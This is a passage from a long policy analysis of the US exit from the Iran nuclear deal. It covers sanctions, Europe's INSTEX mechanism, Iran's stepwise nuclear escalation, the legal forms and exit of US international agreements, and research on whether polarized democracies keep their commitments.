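Sanctions' share of Iran's trouble is harder to determine, because the economy was also badly managed and the country had never been free of sanctions long enough to provide a clean comparison. To try to separate the causes, Laudati and Pesaran built an index of sanctions intensity, *s*, from daily coverage in six newspapers and related it to quarterly economic growth, allowing for oil prices and growth in the rest of the world. In their basic growth equation, *ψ*₀ is the effect of sanctions in the same quarter, *ψ*₁ is the effect one quarter later, and *λ* is the share of one quarter's growth that carries over into the next. A lasting one-unit rise in *s* changes growth by (*ψ*₀ + *ψ*₁)/(1 − *λ*) in the long run.

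"Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy Using Newspaper Coverage" found that the rial overreacts to new sanctions, and that inflation soon rises and output falls. The paper estimates that without sanctions Iran could have grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after 1989 instead of 3 per cent. But about 83 per cent of the variation in growth remained unexplained, and the estimate covers three decades of sanctions, so it does not isolate the cost of Trump's decision. The sudden fall in oil exports after 2018 is better evidence of that cost.

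### Europe's attempts to keep trade going

Europe's first countermeasure was the EU's Blocking Regulation, a 1996 law that forbids European firms to comply with listed American sanctions and lets them sue for damages those sanctions cause. In August 2018 the EU extended it to the sanctions Trump was bringing back, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *France, Germany and UK launch INSTEX to facilitate European trade with Iran* (2019).

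The law put firms in an awkward position but gave them little reason to stay in Iran. A firm that left could cite commercial reasons, and a European fine was a smaller danger than losing the American market. In 2021, three years after most large companies had left, the EU's Court of Justice made that excuse harder to use. In a suit by Iran's Bank Melli against a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, the court held that if the evidence suggested a firm had dropped an Iranian customer to obey American sanctions, the firm had to prove otherwise. But it also told national courts to weigh the losses the firm would suffer by keeping the customer.

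The other countermeasure was a company called INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges. Britain, France and Germany founded it on 31 January 2019 to let European and Iranian firms trade without bank transfers between Europe and Iran. If a German company sold medicine to an Iranian hospital and an Iranian grower sold pistachios to a French shop, the shop's euros would go to the German company, and an Iranian counterpart to INSTEX would pass the hospital's rials to the grower.

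INSTEX could settle trade between Europe and Iran only to the extent that sales in each direction matched. If Europe sold Iran €100 million of goods and bought €20 million, the system could settle €20 million each way, but European exporters would still be owed €80 million. Europe had covered such gaps by buying Iranian oil, but those purchases ended when the exceptions to US sanctions expired in May 2019. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, an analysis whose author had helped propose a company like INSTEX, explains that European governments never found a way to supply the missing euros.

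INSTEX also had modest aims. The UK government's *New mechanism to facilitate trade with Iran*, the founding statement, gave priority to medicine, medical devices and food, most of which American sanctions did not forbid. Drug companies and banks often avoided lawful sales to Iran to be safe, but solving that problem would not have replaced the oil trade. According to Bourse & Bazaar, European finance ministries and central banks often resisted helping a project openly meant to blunt American sanctions.

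INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of medicine for blood conditions, in March 2020. At $50 a barrel, Iran's oil exports in 2017 earned that much roughly every six minutes.

The ten European shareholders of INSTEX voted to dissolve the company in March 2023. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of blocking every later proposal for political reasons, although European exporters wanted to use the system. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, replied that Europe was trying to cover up its failure to become financially independent of the United States, the Financial Tribune reported.

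Both accusations are plausible. Iranian obstruction could explain why there was no second sale of medicine, but even a fully cooperative Iran would not have recovered its oil revenue through INSTEX. Bourse & Bazaar puts most of the blame on Europe for promising a way to support billions of euros in trade and then investing very little in it.

China did more than Europe to replace what Iran had lost, because it kept buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports later recovered to about 1.5 million barrels a day, which EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes* attributes to changes in American policy, lax enforcement and skilful evasion. These sales helped Iran survive, but selling relabelled oil is a poor substitute for open trade and foreign investment. For a government considering a deal with the United States and several other countries, the other signatures add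 little protection if the benefits depend on American firms, banks or markets, because those benefits can stop even if every other government keeps its promises.

### Iran leaves the nuclear limits step by step

Iran waited a year before it reduced its compliance. On 8 May 2019, six days after the oil exceptions expired, it announced that it would no longer observe the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. It gave the remaining participants 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links. When they did not, it announced further steps roughly every two months.

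| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the JCPOA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stockpile limit and began enriching to about 4.5 per cent | 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on developing advanced centrifuges | Small-scale testing only |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment there for 15 years |
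| January 2020 | Renounced any limit on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 older machines enriching at Natanz |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| February 2021 | Stopped the additional inspections that it had accepted under the deal | Wider access for the IAEA |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent | 3.67 per cent |

The 300 kg limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and was equal to about 203 kg of uranium. By the IAEA's count, Iran had 372 kg of enriched uranium in November 2019, 1,021 kg in February 2020 and 2,443 kg in November 2020, twelve times the limit. A year later the total was about the same, at 2,490 kg, but now included about 114 kg enriched to 20 per cent and nearly 18 kg enriched to 60 per cent. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is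 about 90 per cent.

Iran argued that the deal allowed it to stop meeting its commitments while others failed to deliver the promised benefits, and that it could reverse each step. Britain, France and Germany disagreed and triggered the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. They later said that Iran had twice refused opportunities to return to the deal, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *JCPoA* (2023).

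O'Sullivan calls the American exit the decisive catalyst for Iran's nuclear escalation. The timing largely supports her, at least for 2019. Iran complied while it still hoped for some economic benefits, began to exceed the deal's limits when its last legal oil sales ended, and moved in small steps that left room to bargain. The much larger steps of 2021 also had other causes. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent days after an explosion at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. But while the deal was working, Iran had held back from such steps to keep its benefits, and by 2021 few of those benefits remained.

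The exit also hurt the Iranians who had argued for the deal. On the day Trump announced it, Preble (2018), in *Can America's Credibility Survive the Death of the Iran Nuclear Deal?*, predicted that their domestic opponents would call them fools for believing American assurances. In 2021 Ebrahim Raisi, a hardliner, succeeded President Hassan Rouhani, whose government had negotiated the agreement. The exit probably helped the hardliners, but the election is weak evidence of how much, because the authorities had barred Raisi's strongest rivals from running.

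### Could the pressure have produced a better deal?

Supporters of the exit had a serious argument that more pressure might produce a stricter agreement, since pressure had helped produce the first one. Katzman's *Iran Sanctions*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that American secondary sanctions helped cut Iran's crude exports by more than half between 2011 and 2015, and that many experts credit sanctions with helping to bring about the JCPOA. After the exit, the United States cut Iran's oil exports by more than four-fifths without help from the UN and against the wishes of its European allies, which is impressive evidence of American power.

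In May 2018 Pompeo set out twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment and the withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria. In return he offered to lift sanctions and restore diplomatic relations. When Trump left office in January 2021, there was no new agreement. Iran had accepted none of the demands and was enriching uranium to 20 per cent. Katzman judged that sanctions had hurt Iran's economy but had arguably not changed its main aims of spreading its influence in the region and building missiles and armed drones.

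One reply is that the policy needed more time. But the IMF, which had first predicted that Iran's economy would shrink by 6 per cent in the year from March 2020, later estimated that it grew by 1.5 per cent, USIP reported. That suggests that Iran was adapting. Ghasseminejad (2021), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favoured the pressure, argued that Iran's own statistics did not support the IMF's estimate. If he is right, Iran was closer to breaking point than the estimate implied, and four more years of strict enforcement might have forced it to negotiate.

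Apart from the difference in time, the sanctions before the 2015 deal had European support, and the deal let Iran keep some enrichment. In 2018 Washington asked for much more, after showing how quickly it could withdraw sanctions relief even though Iran had complied. Drawing on earlier research into coercion, O'Sullivan argues that a threat fails if the target doesn't expect compliance to bring relief.

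If the pressure needed more than one presidency to work, as its supporters argue, Iran had reason to hold out for the next election, which weakens their case. Washington and Tehran did not sign another agreement until June 2026, after wars in 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to credit the 2018 sanctions for it.

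## Can one American president bind the next?

The United States could leave the JCPOA in a day partly because of the legal form Barack Obama chose for it. A president can make a promise to a foreign government in several legal forms, which differ a good deal in whose consent he needs but much less in how easily a later president can leave.

### Four forms of promise

The weakest kind of international commitment is a political one, which the president can make alone and which is not legally binding. Mulligan (2018), in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, notes that it may still carry moral and political weight. A sole executive agreement binds the United States under international law, but the president also makes it alone, on his own constitutional authority. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was a sole executive agreement.

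A congressional-executive agreement is also binding. It rests on a statute, which needs a majority in both houses of Congress. Congress usually passes the statute in advance to authorize agreements of a certain kind. It rarely votes on a finished text, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A treaty is the most demanding form, because two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify it.

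| Form | Who must agree to enter | Who can leave | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political commitment | President alone | President alone, at once | JCPOA |
| Sole executive agreement | President alone | President alone, on the agreement's exit terms | Vietnam peace agreement |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority of each house | Probably the president alone, though only Congress can repeal the statute | NAFTA |
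| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president alone, on the treaty's exit terms | ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties |

International law treats the three binding forms alike, so the ranking reflects only how much domestic support a president needs for each. Presidents mostly choose the forms that need less support. Treaties have made up less than 7 per cent of American international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

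Some scholars would rank the forms differently. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argues that a president will generally find it harder to leave a congressional-executive agreement than a treaty. A president cannot repeal a statute. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict at the Interface of International and Domestic* (Helfer 2019) explains that if a president quit NAFTA, the United States could stop being a party while the law that carried out the agreement stayed in force at home. But Congress sometimes writes these laws to lapse when the president ends the agreement, as it did for the free trade agreement with South Korea. The statute also offers little protection for promises of restraint, because a promise not to deploy a missile, unlike a promise to charge low tariffs, usually doesn't need a law to carry it out.

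### Why the Iran deal took the weakest form

In July 2015 a congressman asked John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, why the JCPOA was not a treaty. Kerry answered that it had become impossible to get treaties through the Senate. The Senate's makeup supports his answer, at least for this deal. Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats, and 47 of them had signed an open letter to Iran's leaders attacking the negotiations. USIP's *GOP Letter and Responses* names the seven who had not. If all seven had joined every Democrat and independent, the deal would have had 53 votes, 14 short of the 67 that a treaty needs in a full Senate.

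Tom Cotton, a first-term senator from Arkansas, organized the letter, which was released on 9 March 2015, four months before the deal. The letter, published by his office in *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter to the Leaders*, warned that the next president could revoke an agreement that Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". It added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of the signatories would remain in office well beyond that, "perhaps decades".

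The senators were slightly wrong about the law but right that a later president could revoke the deal. They wrote that Congress ratifies treaties, whereas the Senate consents and the president ratifies. They also said they would regard an unapproved deal as "nothing more than an executive agreement", which overstated its legal status, because an executive agreement is legally binding and Obama treated the JCPOA as a political commitment. Obama accused them of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran", according to the Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that a president who revoked the agreement would be violating international law.

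In May 2015, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required Obama to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, for congressional review and barred him from lifting statutory sanctions during the review. Congress could block the sanctions relief by passing a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

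The act therefore let the deal survive with the support of only 34 senators, whereas a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. In September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 required, so the resolution failed without Obama having to veto it. Ethics & International Affairs' *American Reliability* (2018), a blog post written in the week of the American exit, calls the act a jury-rigged compromise that let members of Congress vote against the deal without blocking it. The support of 42 senators was enough for Obama to enter the deal but could not keep his successor in it.

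The way the United States delivered sanctions relief made leaving even easier. Obama suspended Congress's sanctions laws by signing waivers, which the president had to renew every few months, and the deal committed Washington to seek repeal only after eight years. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) explains that Congress had left the decision to waive sanctions to the president. Trump therefore needed no vote to restore the penalties. If Congress had repealed the laws, he could still have used emergency powers to impose new sanctions, but he would have had to rebuild much of the system.

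The UN Security Council might have given the promise some legal force without the Senate. Its Resolution 2231 "calls upon" all UN members to support the deal and refrain from undermining it. Lawyers disagree over whether that phrase urges compliance, orders it, or is deliberately ambiguous. In 1971 the International Court of Justice found similar words about dealings with South Africa binding, but it relied on the history of that dispute and set no general rule for the phrase. Even if the resolution did oblige the United States to keep the sanctions off, the Council was unlikely to enforce that obligation, because the United States can veto its resolutions.

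### Senate approval did not prevent exit

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988, and it consented to the Open Skies Treaty in 1993. Later presidents left all three without asking the Senate. The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it ends them. Helfer reports the same gap in most written constitutions. Only 43 of 190 deal with treaty exit, although 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some withdrawals.

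Members of Congress have asked the courts to decide whether a president can end a treaty alone. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the American defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members sued, arguing that Carter needed the consent of Congress or the Senate. In December 1979, before the treaty ended, the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*.

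The justices gave different reasons for not deciding the case. Four thought the dispute was a political question, meaning one for the president and Congress to settle without judges. Justice Lewis Powell rejected that reasoning but thought the case premature, because Congress as a body had not confronted Carter. The court never held that a president may end a treaty alone, but its refusal to decide let Carter do so, which Helfer describes as approval in practice.

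Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other House members brought a similar suit against Bush over the ABM withdrawal in June 2002, just before it took effect. Federal district judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* that December. He held that the members had suffered no personal injury that would entitle them to sue, and that the case also raised a political question.

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to limit the executive's power to withdraw from treaties. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the prime minister needed Parliament's approval before giving notice to leave the European Union. A month later a South African court found the government's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court unconstitutional, and the government revoked it. Neither ruling prevented withdrawal if a majority of legislators supported it, and Britain did leave the EU. But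 foreign governments dealing with either country could expect its legislature to have a say.

### Can Congress make leaving harder?

Congress tried to delay any US exit from the Open Skies Treaty through a defence law of December 2019, which required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before it told the other members that the United States was leaving. Trump objected to the requirement when he signed the law, and in May 2020 his administration notified the other members without waiting the 120 days. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, later defended this by arguing that the requirement unconstitutionally interfered with the president's power over treaties.

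No court stopped the withdrawal. Joe Biden criticized it as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration decided not to rejoin, citing Russian violations. Rejoining might have required a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, even though one president had been able to withdraw on his own.

Congress set a stronger rule for NATO in December 2023, when it barred the president from withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The law also bars funding for an unauthorized withdrawal. Its chief sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who had signed the 2015 letter telling Iran that a president could easily revoke a deal.

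Powell's objection in the Taiwan case would not apply to the NATO law, because Congress has now taken a position that a president would have to defy. A court is therefore more likely to rule, but the outcome is hard to predict. The Office of Legal Counsel's argument about Open Skies would apply to this law too, and somebody with a right to sue would have to bring the case. Other members might also accept an American notice of withdrawal as valid whatever a US court ruled, since a breach of domestic procedure counts for little under international law. Even if the law kept the United States formally in the alliance, it would not make a president willing to defend an ally.

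A law of this type would protect a restraint pledge better than Senate consent does, because it would require a second decision when a president wanted to withdraw. None of the four agreements that the United States left had such protection. But Congress would probably be less willing to pass such a law for a promise to an adversary than it was for a popular alliance.

### Promises the Senate never approved

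Presidents have sometimes kept promises that the Senate did not approve. Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Swaine reports in *Samsons or Methuselahs* that the Senate insisted on a treaty, although its predecessor, SALT I, had been a congressional-executive agreement. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which never took place.

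Both governments nevertheless said they would observe the limits. Ronald Reagan, who had attacked SALT II when he ran for president, continued the policy as long as the Soviet Union did the same. In 1985 he retired a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit. In May 1986 he accused Moscow of violations and announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions. The United States exceeded a limit that November.

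The unratified SALT II treaty restrained American forces for about seven years, more than five of them under Reagan, who had opposed it. The JCPOA lasted less than sixteen months under Trump. One likely reason for the difference is that the Soviet Union could have answered an American breach by adding warheads to missiles it already had. Iran could respond by enriching more uranium, but it was far weaker and had shipped most of its enriched stock abroad.

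Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in 1996. The Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the required two-thirds. The United States had stopped explosive testing in 1992 and did not resume after the defeat, even though George W. Bush opposed ratification. It already had data from more than a thousand tests, so it gave up less by stopping than a newer nuclear power would have.

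That moratorium has continued at each president's discretion. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Under a ratified treaty, Trump would have had to give formal notice of withdrawal or break the law to resume explosive testing, but as the ABM case shows, he could have withdrawn without winning a vote.

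### Do treaties last longer than other agreements?

The best-known attempt to measure whether the legal form matters is Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), which statistically compares treaties with executive agreements, chiefly congressional-executive ones. His data cover 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He used successive editions of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's published list of agreements in force, to find when each agreement dropped off the list.

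Nyarko then applied survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here it estimates the chance that an agreement in force at the start of a year will have ended by the close of it. To illustrate with invented figures, if 2 per cent of treaties and 4 per cent of executive agreements ended each year, about 67 per cent of the treaties would remain after twenty years but only 44 per cent of the executive agreements. After accounting for the subject, the partner country, the president and the strength of the parties in Congress, Nyarko still found that treaties lasted significantly longer.

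Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks the study left out the most important variable. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she points out that governments design many agreements to expire. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four short agreements on American farm exports, changing the goods and amounts each time. A count of which agreements survived would record several as ended, although the cooperation continued. Her random sample of agreements from around the world has 76 that include the United States. Among those, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term.

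Swaine adds that the State Department's list does not give the reason an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. An agreement can also stay on the list even though one side has been violating it for years. Nyarko is cautious about what causes the difference, and these objections make it hard to treat the result as a measure of reliability.

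The study is also limited as evidence on arms control because none of the four American exits counts against treaties in it. The ABM Treaty is too old for the data, and the JCPOA was not a binding agreement. The INF and Open Skies treaties fall within the period, but the United States left them after 2012, so the study counts them as survivors.

Treaties may also last longer because the agreements that can win 67 Senate votes are usually ones both parties can accept. Such agreements would probably last longer than average in any form. If so, making an unpopular deal a treaty would not make it last as long as treaties usually do, even if the Senate could be persuaded to approve it.

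After Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, Russia still demanded a binding agreement on arms cuts instead of the parallel, non-binding pledges he had offered. American senators demanded a treaty, and the two presidents signed one in May 2002, three weeks before the ABM withdrawal took effect. The Russian government evidently saw some value in a formal commitment, even from a president who was using another treaty's exit clause at the time.

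### The warning to Iran

Defenders of the 2018 exit can argue that it is weak evidence about American reliability because Iran knew the risk. Obama had not won over Congress, and 47 senators had warned in writing that the next president could revoke the deal, but Iran concluded it anyway. On this view, Iran accepted a promise from one administration, and that administration kept it. Ethics & International Affairs describes both sides as gambling. Obama hoped that later presidents would accept the deal, and Iran's leaders signed when few people expected Trump to win.

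The argument is right that if Tehran already thought in 2015 that a Republican president would probably leave the deal, the 2018 exit should have changed its estimate only a little. A government that had expected the United States to keep any promise a president made, whatever Congress thought, would have had to revise its view far more.

The exit can still count against American reliability, because a state is hard to rely on when its opposition announces that it will drop an agreement and then does so in office. The warning came from people who could not speak for the United States at the time, while the government that could was asking Iran for large concessions in return for sanctions relief that was to last for years. If that promise was good only until January 2017, Iran was conceding too much for it, and American negotiators had no incentive to say so.

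Iran could not have protected itself by insisting on a treaty either. The Senate would not have approved one, so the demand would have ended the talks. Iran faced the same problem when it later asked for a guarantee that would survive a change of president. Even with Senate approval, a later president could have left the deal, as Bush left the ABM Treaty.

The senators' letter suggests that a foreign government should check whether the opposition says it will keep an American promise before relying on it. A politician who opposes an agreement when it is signed may still observe it in office, as Reagan did for years with SALT II. But the JCPOA's opponents had told Iran what they meant to do, and a rival that hears a similar warning about another agreement now has a precedent for believing it.

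## Do democracies keep their promises better?

Presidents left these agreements easily, which seems to conflict with a common view in political science that democracies keep their promises better than autocracies do. Elections let voters punish a leader who goes back on the country's word, although they also replace leaders often, which might make a democracy's promises less reliable.

*Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) lists three advantages that researchers see in democracies: stable foreign policies, credible signals to adversaries and reliable commitments to allies. All three depend on leaders having to answer to voters, opposition parties, legislatures and judges. Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, argues that partisan division is eroding these advantages.

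### Why elections might make promises safer

The best-known mechanism is audience costs, the domestic political damage a leader suffers for going back on a public commitment. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience costs of backing down rise as the public confrontation continues. A bluffing leader has reason to stop early, so one who keeps escalating shows the adversary that the threat is probably real. If democratic leaders face higher audience costs, adversaries should find their threats easier to believe.

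The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose a president would gain from breaking an agreement but would lose more at home for doing it. He keeps the agreement. A foreign government that can see he would lose more than he gained can rely on the promise, even if it knows he would like to break it.

Other scholars looked beyond the individual leader. Kurt Gaubatz argued in 1996 that the values and institutions of liberal democracies help their commitments last, despite an old worry that voters change their minds. Lisa Martin argued in 2000 that having to win over legislators makes an agreement harder to reach, but that their support shows foreigners the promise has domestic backing. Charles Lipson argued that democracies have "contracting advantages" because they conduct much of their politics in the open, which lets a partner see when a commitment is at risk, and because they have orderly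 successions and constitutional procedures for making lasting commitments.

Some of this fits the Iran deal. Iran had clear warning that the United States might withdraw, because 47 senators said publicly that the next president could revoke the deal. But Senate approval did not stop presidents from withdrawing from arms control treaties.

A bigger problem with audience costs is that they fall on the person who made the commitment. Obama would have suffered politically for abandoning the JCPOA, but Trump had made a different commitment to his voters. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) describes undoing Obama's policies as the unifying theme of Trump's 2016 foreign policy platform. By 2018, Trump risked disappointing his supporters if he stayed in the deal.

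### The evidence from alliances

Most of the evidence on whether democracies keep promises concerns military alliances, which are written agreements that wars test. Alliances between democracies have lasted longer than alliances between autocracies or between a democracy and an autocracy. Brett Ashley Leeds and her co-authors studied whether states honour an alliance when an ally calls on them. According to IGCC, a University of California research institute, researchers usually conclude that democracies form more lasting alliances and honour them at higher rates. Other states seem to act on this belief. Between 1950 and 2001, alliances with democracies were associated with lower military spending, which would be reckless if democracies usually abandoned their allies.

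Democracies may have a good record partly because they promise less, which leaves them fewer chances to break their word. In alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, democracies that allied with one another were more likely to promise future consultation instead of committing to fight. Their defence pacts were also more likely to limit the conditions under which a member had to join a war.

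In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch object to measuring reliability by how long an alliance lasts. They argue that democracies gain the most from formal alliances because their informal commitments are weak, so a democracy may need a treaty to overcome other states' doubts. In their account, following foreign policy takes voters time and effort, which gives organized interest groups an advantage, and each new government has its own supporters to reward. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore tested whether allies actually intervened, and concluded that democracies may be the less reliable partners.

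Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the idea that democracies make more believable threats, finding no good evidence that their military threats worked better than those of other states. Their evidence concerns resolve, so it doesn't settle whether democracies keep agreements. But research on past crises has also found that authoritarian governments did not understand audience costs in the way the theory requires, and that problem applies to promises too. If Iran's government does not expect American voters to punish a president for an empty threat, it has little reason to expect them to punish him for breaking a promise to Iran.

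The alliance record is also an imperfect guide to pledges of restraint, because allies usually want the same outcome in a war and honouring the treaty may serve a state's interests anyway. A president who keeps a pledge to an adversary, by contrast, gives up something useful for the benefit of a country that many of his voters dislike.

### Who punishes a president for leaving?

Partisan division can make *a* very small. Many voters who object to an exit would never have supported the president, and his own supporters tend to excuse it. Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Gene Park, in *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023), tested how partisanship affects American voters' willingness to defend South Korea. They suggest that ideological division can lower the domestic penalty for reneging, because a president can rely on loyal members of his party.

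In an interview, Myrick described an experiment on this kind of partisan loyalty. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises with an adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Trump. Respondents tended to approve of a policy from their own party's president and disapprove of the same policy from the other party's. The effect was stronger among strong partisans. The scenarios involved crises rather than treaties, but a president who leaves an agreement relies on the same loyalty.

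Opinion on the actual exits also followed party lines. On 7 July 2020, about six weeks after Trump gave notice that the US would leave the Open Skies Treaty, a polling group at Western Kentucky University surveyed 1,026 Americans online. Riehl's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, first published in the Fletcher School's journal, describes the survey. Everyone read a short account of the treaty and the planned exit. One group read nothing else, a second also read the Pentagon's complaint about Russian violations, a third also read a Democratic committee chairman's defence of the treaty, and a fourth read both arguments.

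Across the four groups, 67.7 per cent of Republicans supported the exit and 74.5 per cent of Democrats opposed it. Riehl reports only these averages, so his article doesn't show whether either argument changed anyone's mind. In earlier polls he cites, 74 per cent of Democrats opposed leaving the INF Treaty, which Russia had broken, and 84 per cent opposed leaving the JCPOA, with which Iran was complying. Republicans distinguished more between the two, with 73 per cent supporting the INF exit but only 51 per cent the JCPOA exit.

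Republican voters do not seem to have been demanding an exit from the Iran deal. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has repeatedly asked Americans whether the United States should take part in an agreement that eases sanctions in return for strict nuclear limits, without naming a president. *Six in 10 Americans Support US Participation in a Nuclear Agreement* (El Baz and Smeltz, 2025) reports that only 35 per cent of Republicans said it should not in 2018, compared with 57 per cent in April 2025.

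A president can also create support for an exit by announcing it. In early January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate told some Americans that experts expected the country to leave the Paris climate agreement. They told others that it would probably stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. Their summary of the results, *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026), reports that people who expected an exit supported the agreement less, especially Republicans. When the researchers questioned some of the same people again after Trump announced the withdrawal on 20 January, Republican support had fallen by 9.3 percentage points.

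That fall is weaker evidence than the experiment, because other news could have influenced respondents between the two surveys, and the article does not give sample sizes. But both results suggest that a president's supporters lower their opinion of an agreement because he left it. If so, they are unlikely to punish him for leaving.

Specialists were much less forgiving of the JCPOA exit. In a late 2017 survey of 1,541 international relations scholars at American universities, 94 per cent said they would disapprove if Trump withdrew unilaterally. So did 83 per cent of the hawks, defined as those who considered military intervention effective. Susan Peterson, Ryan Powers and Michael Tierney published these results in Good Authority the week after the exit. Scholars could explain how the exit would damage American reliability, but they had no power to punish Trump for it.

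The opposing party may even gain from reversing what its predecessor did. In 2017, Stanford political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued that partisan division harms foreign policy. According to a summary of his argument by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, presidents struggle to win bipartisan support for treaties or military action, the parties cannot agree on the lessons of past failures, and foreign powers can exploit the division. Schultz also warned that sharp policy changes when a new party takes office make it harder to give commitments to allies and adversaries.

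Musgrave (2019), in *International Hegemony Meets Domestic Politics*, argues that a party can reward its core voters or distinguish itself from its rival by attacking a policy that serves the country's position in the world. Other governments then expect less from future cooperation. Musgrave also argues that the conditions behind this existed long before the 2016 election and would have persisted whoever had won.

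The Iran negotiations show how this can spoil a useful tactic. A president can often get better terms by telling the other side that Congress will reject a weak deal. According to Myrick, people in the Obama White House at first expected moderate Republicans to support an agreement. But as the 2016 presidential primaries approached, Republicans in Congress had more reason to contradict the White House openly and perhaps to derail the talks. Cotton's letter told Iran's leaders that even good terms might not last, which gave them less reason to make concessions.

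American foreign policy is still less divided than these examples suggest. Myrick points out that the parties in South Korea, Taiwan and Israel disagree more about foreign and security policy than the American parties do. In the United States, both parties often support sanctions on adversaries, defence spending, and investment to compete with rival powers in technology. That agreement should reassure an ally that wants protection more than an adversary that wants a pledge of restraint, because such a pledge would limit the sanctions, weapons and new technology that both parties support.

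### Do other countries notice the division?

Myrick's 2022 paper tested whether Britons trusted the United States less when they thought about its divisions. In October 2018 she surveyed about 2,000 British adults. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy, another read that they increasingly disliked each other, and a control group read neither text. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

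Reading about policy disagreement made respondents 7 percentage points more likely to reject the idea that the United States would be a reliable future partner. It also made them less willing to enter future agreements with the country, but had no significant effect on their belief that the United States would defend Britain or keep its existing commitments. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any of the six answers. This pattern supports Schultz's argument, since the British respondents seemed to worry more about a change of policy than about American quarrels themselves.

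The effects were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but respondents had read only a short text, and the control group already had a fairly low opinion of American reliability, so there was less trust to lose. The respondents were also members of the British public, who don't negotiate treaties. In *Featured Graduate Student Research*, Myrick describes a second experiment on 150 members of the British Parliament. Myrick says that across the two studies, division did more harm to America's long-term reputation than to confidence in its immediate security commitments.

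In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) examined several kinds of political division separately. In August 2024 they surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain, asking each to imagine the American government of 2028. They randomly varied the president's party, whether he was moderate or very partisan, which party controlled Congress, and whether the public was highly polarized. The survey described the government as divided if the president's party did not control Congress.

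| Feature of the imagined government | Effect on favourable views of it (percentage points) | Effect on trust in its promise of nuclear protection (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 | −5.3 |
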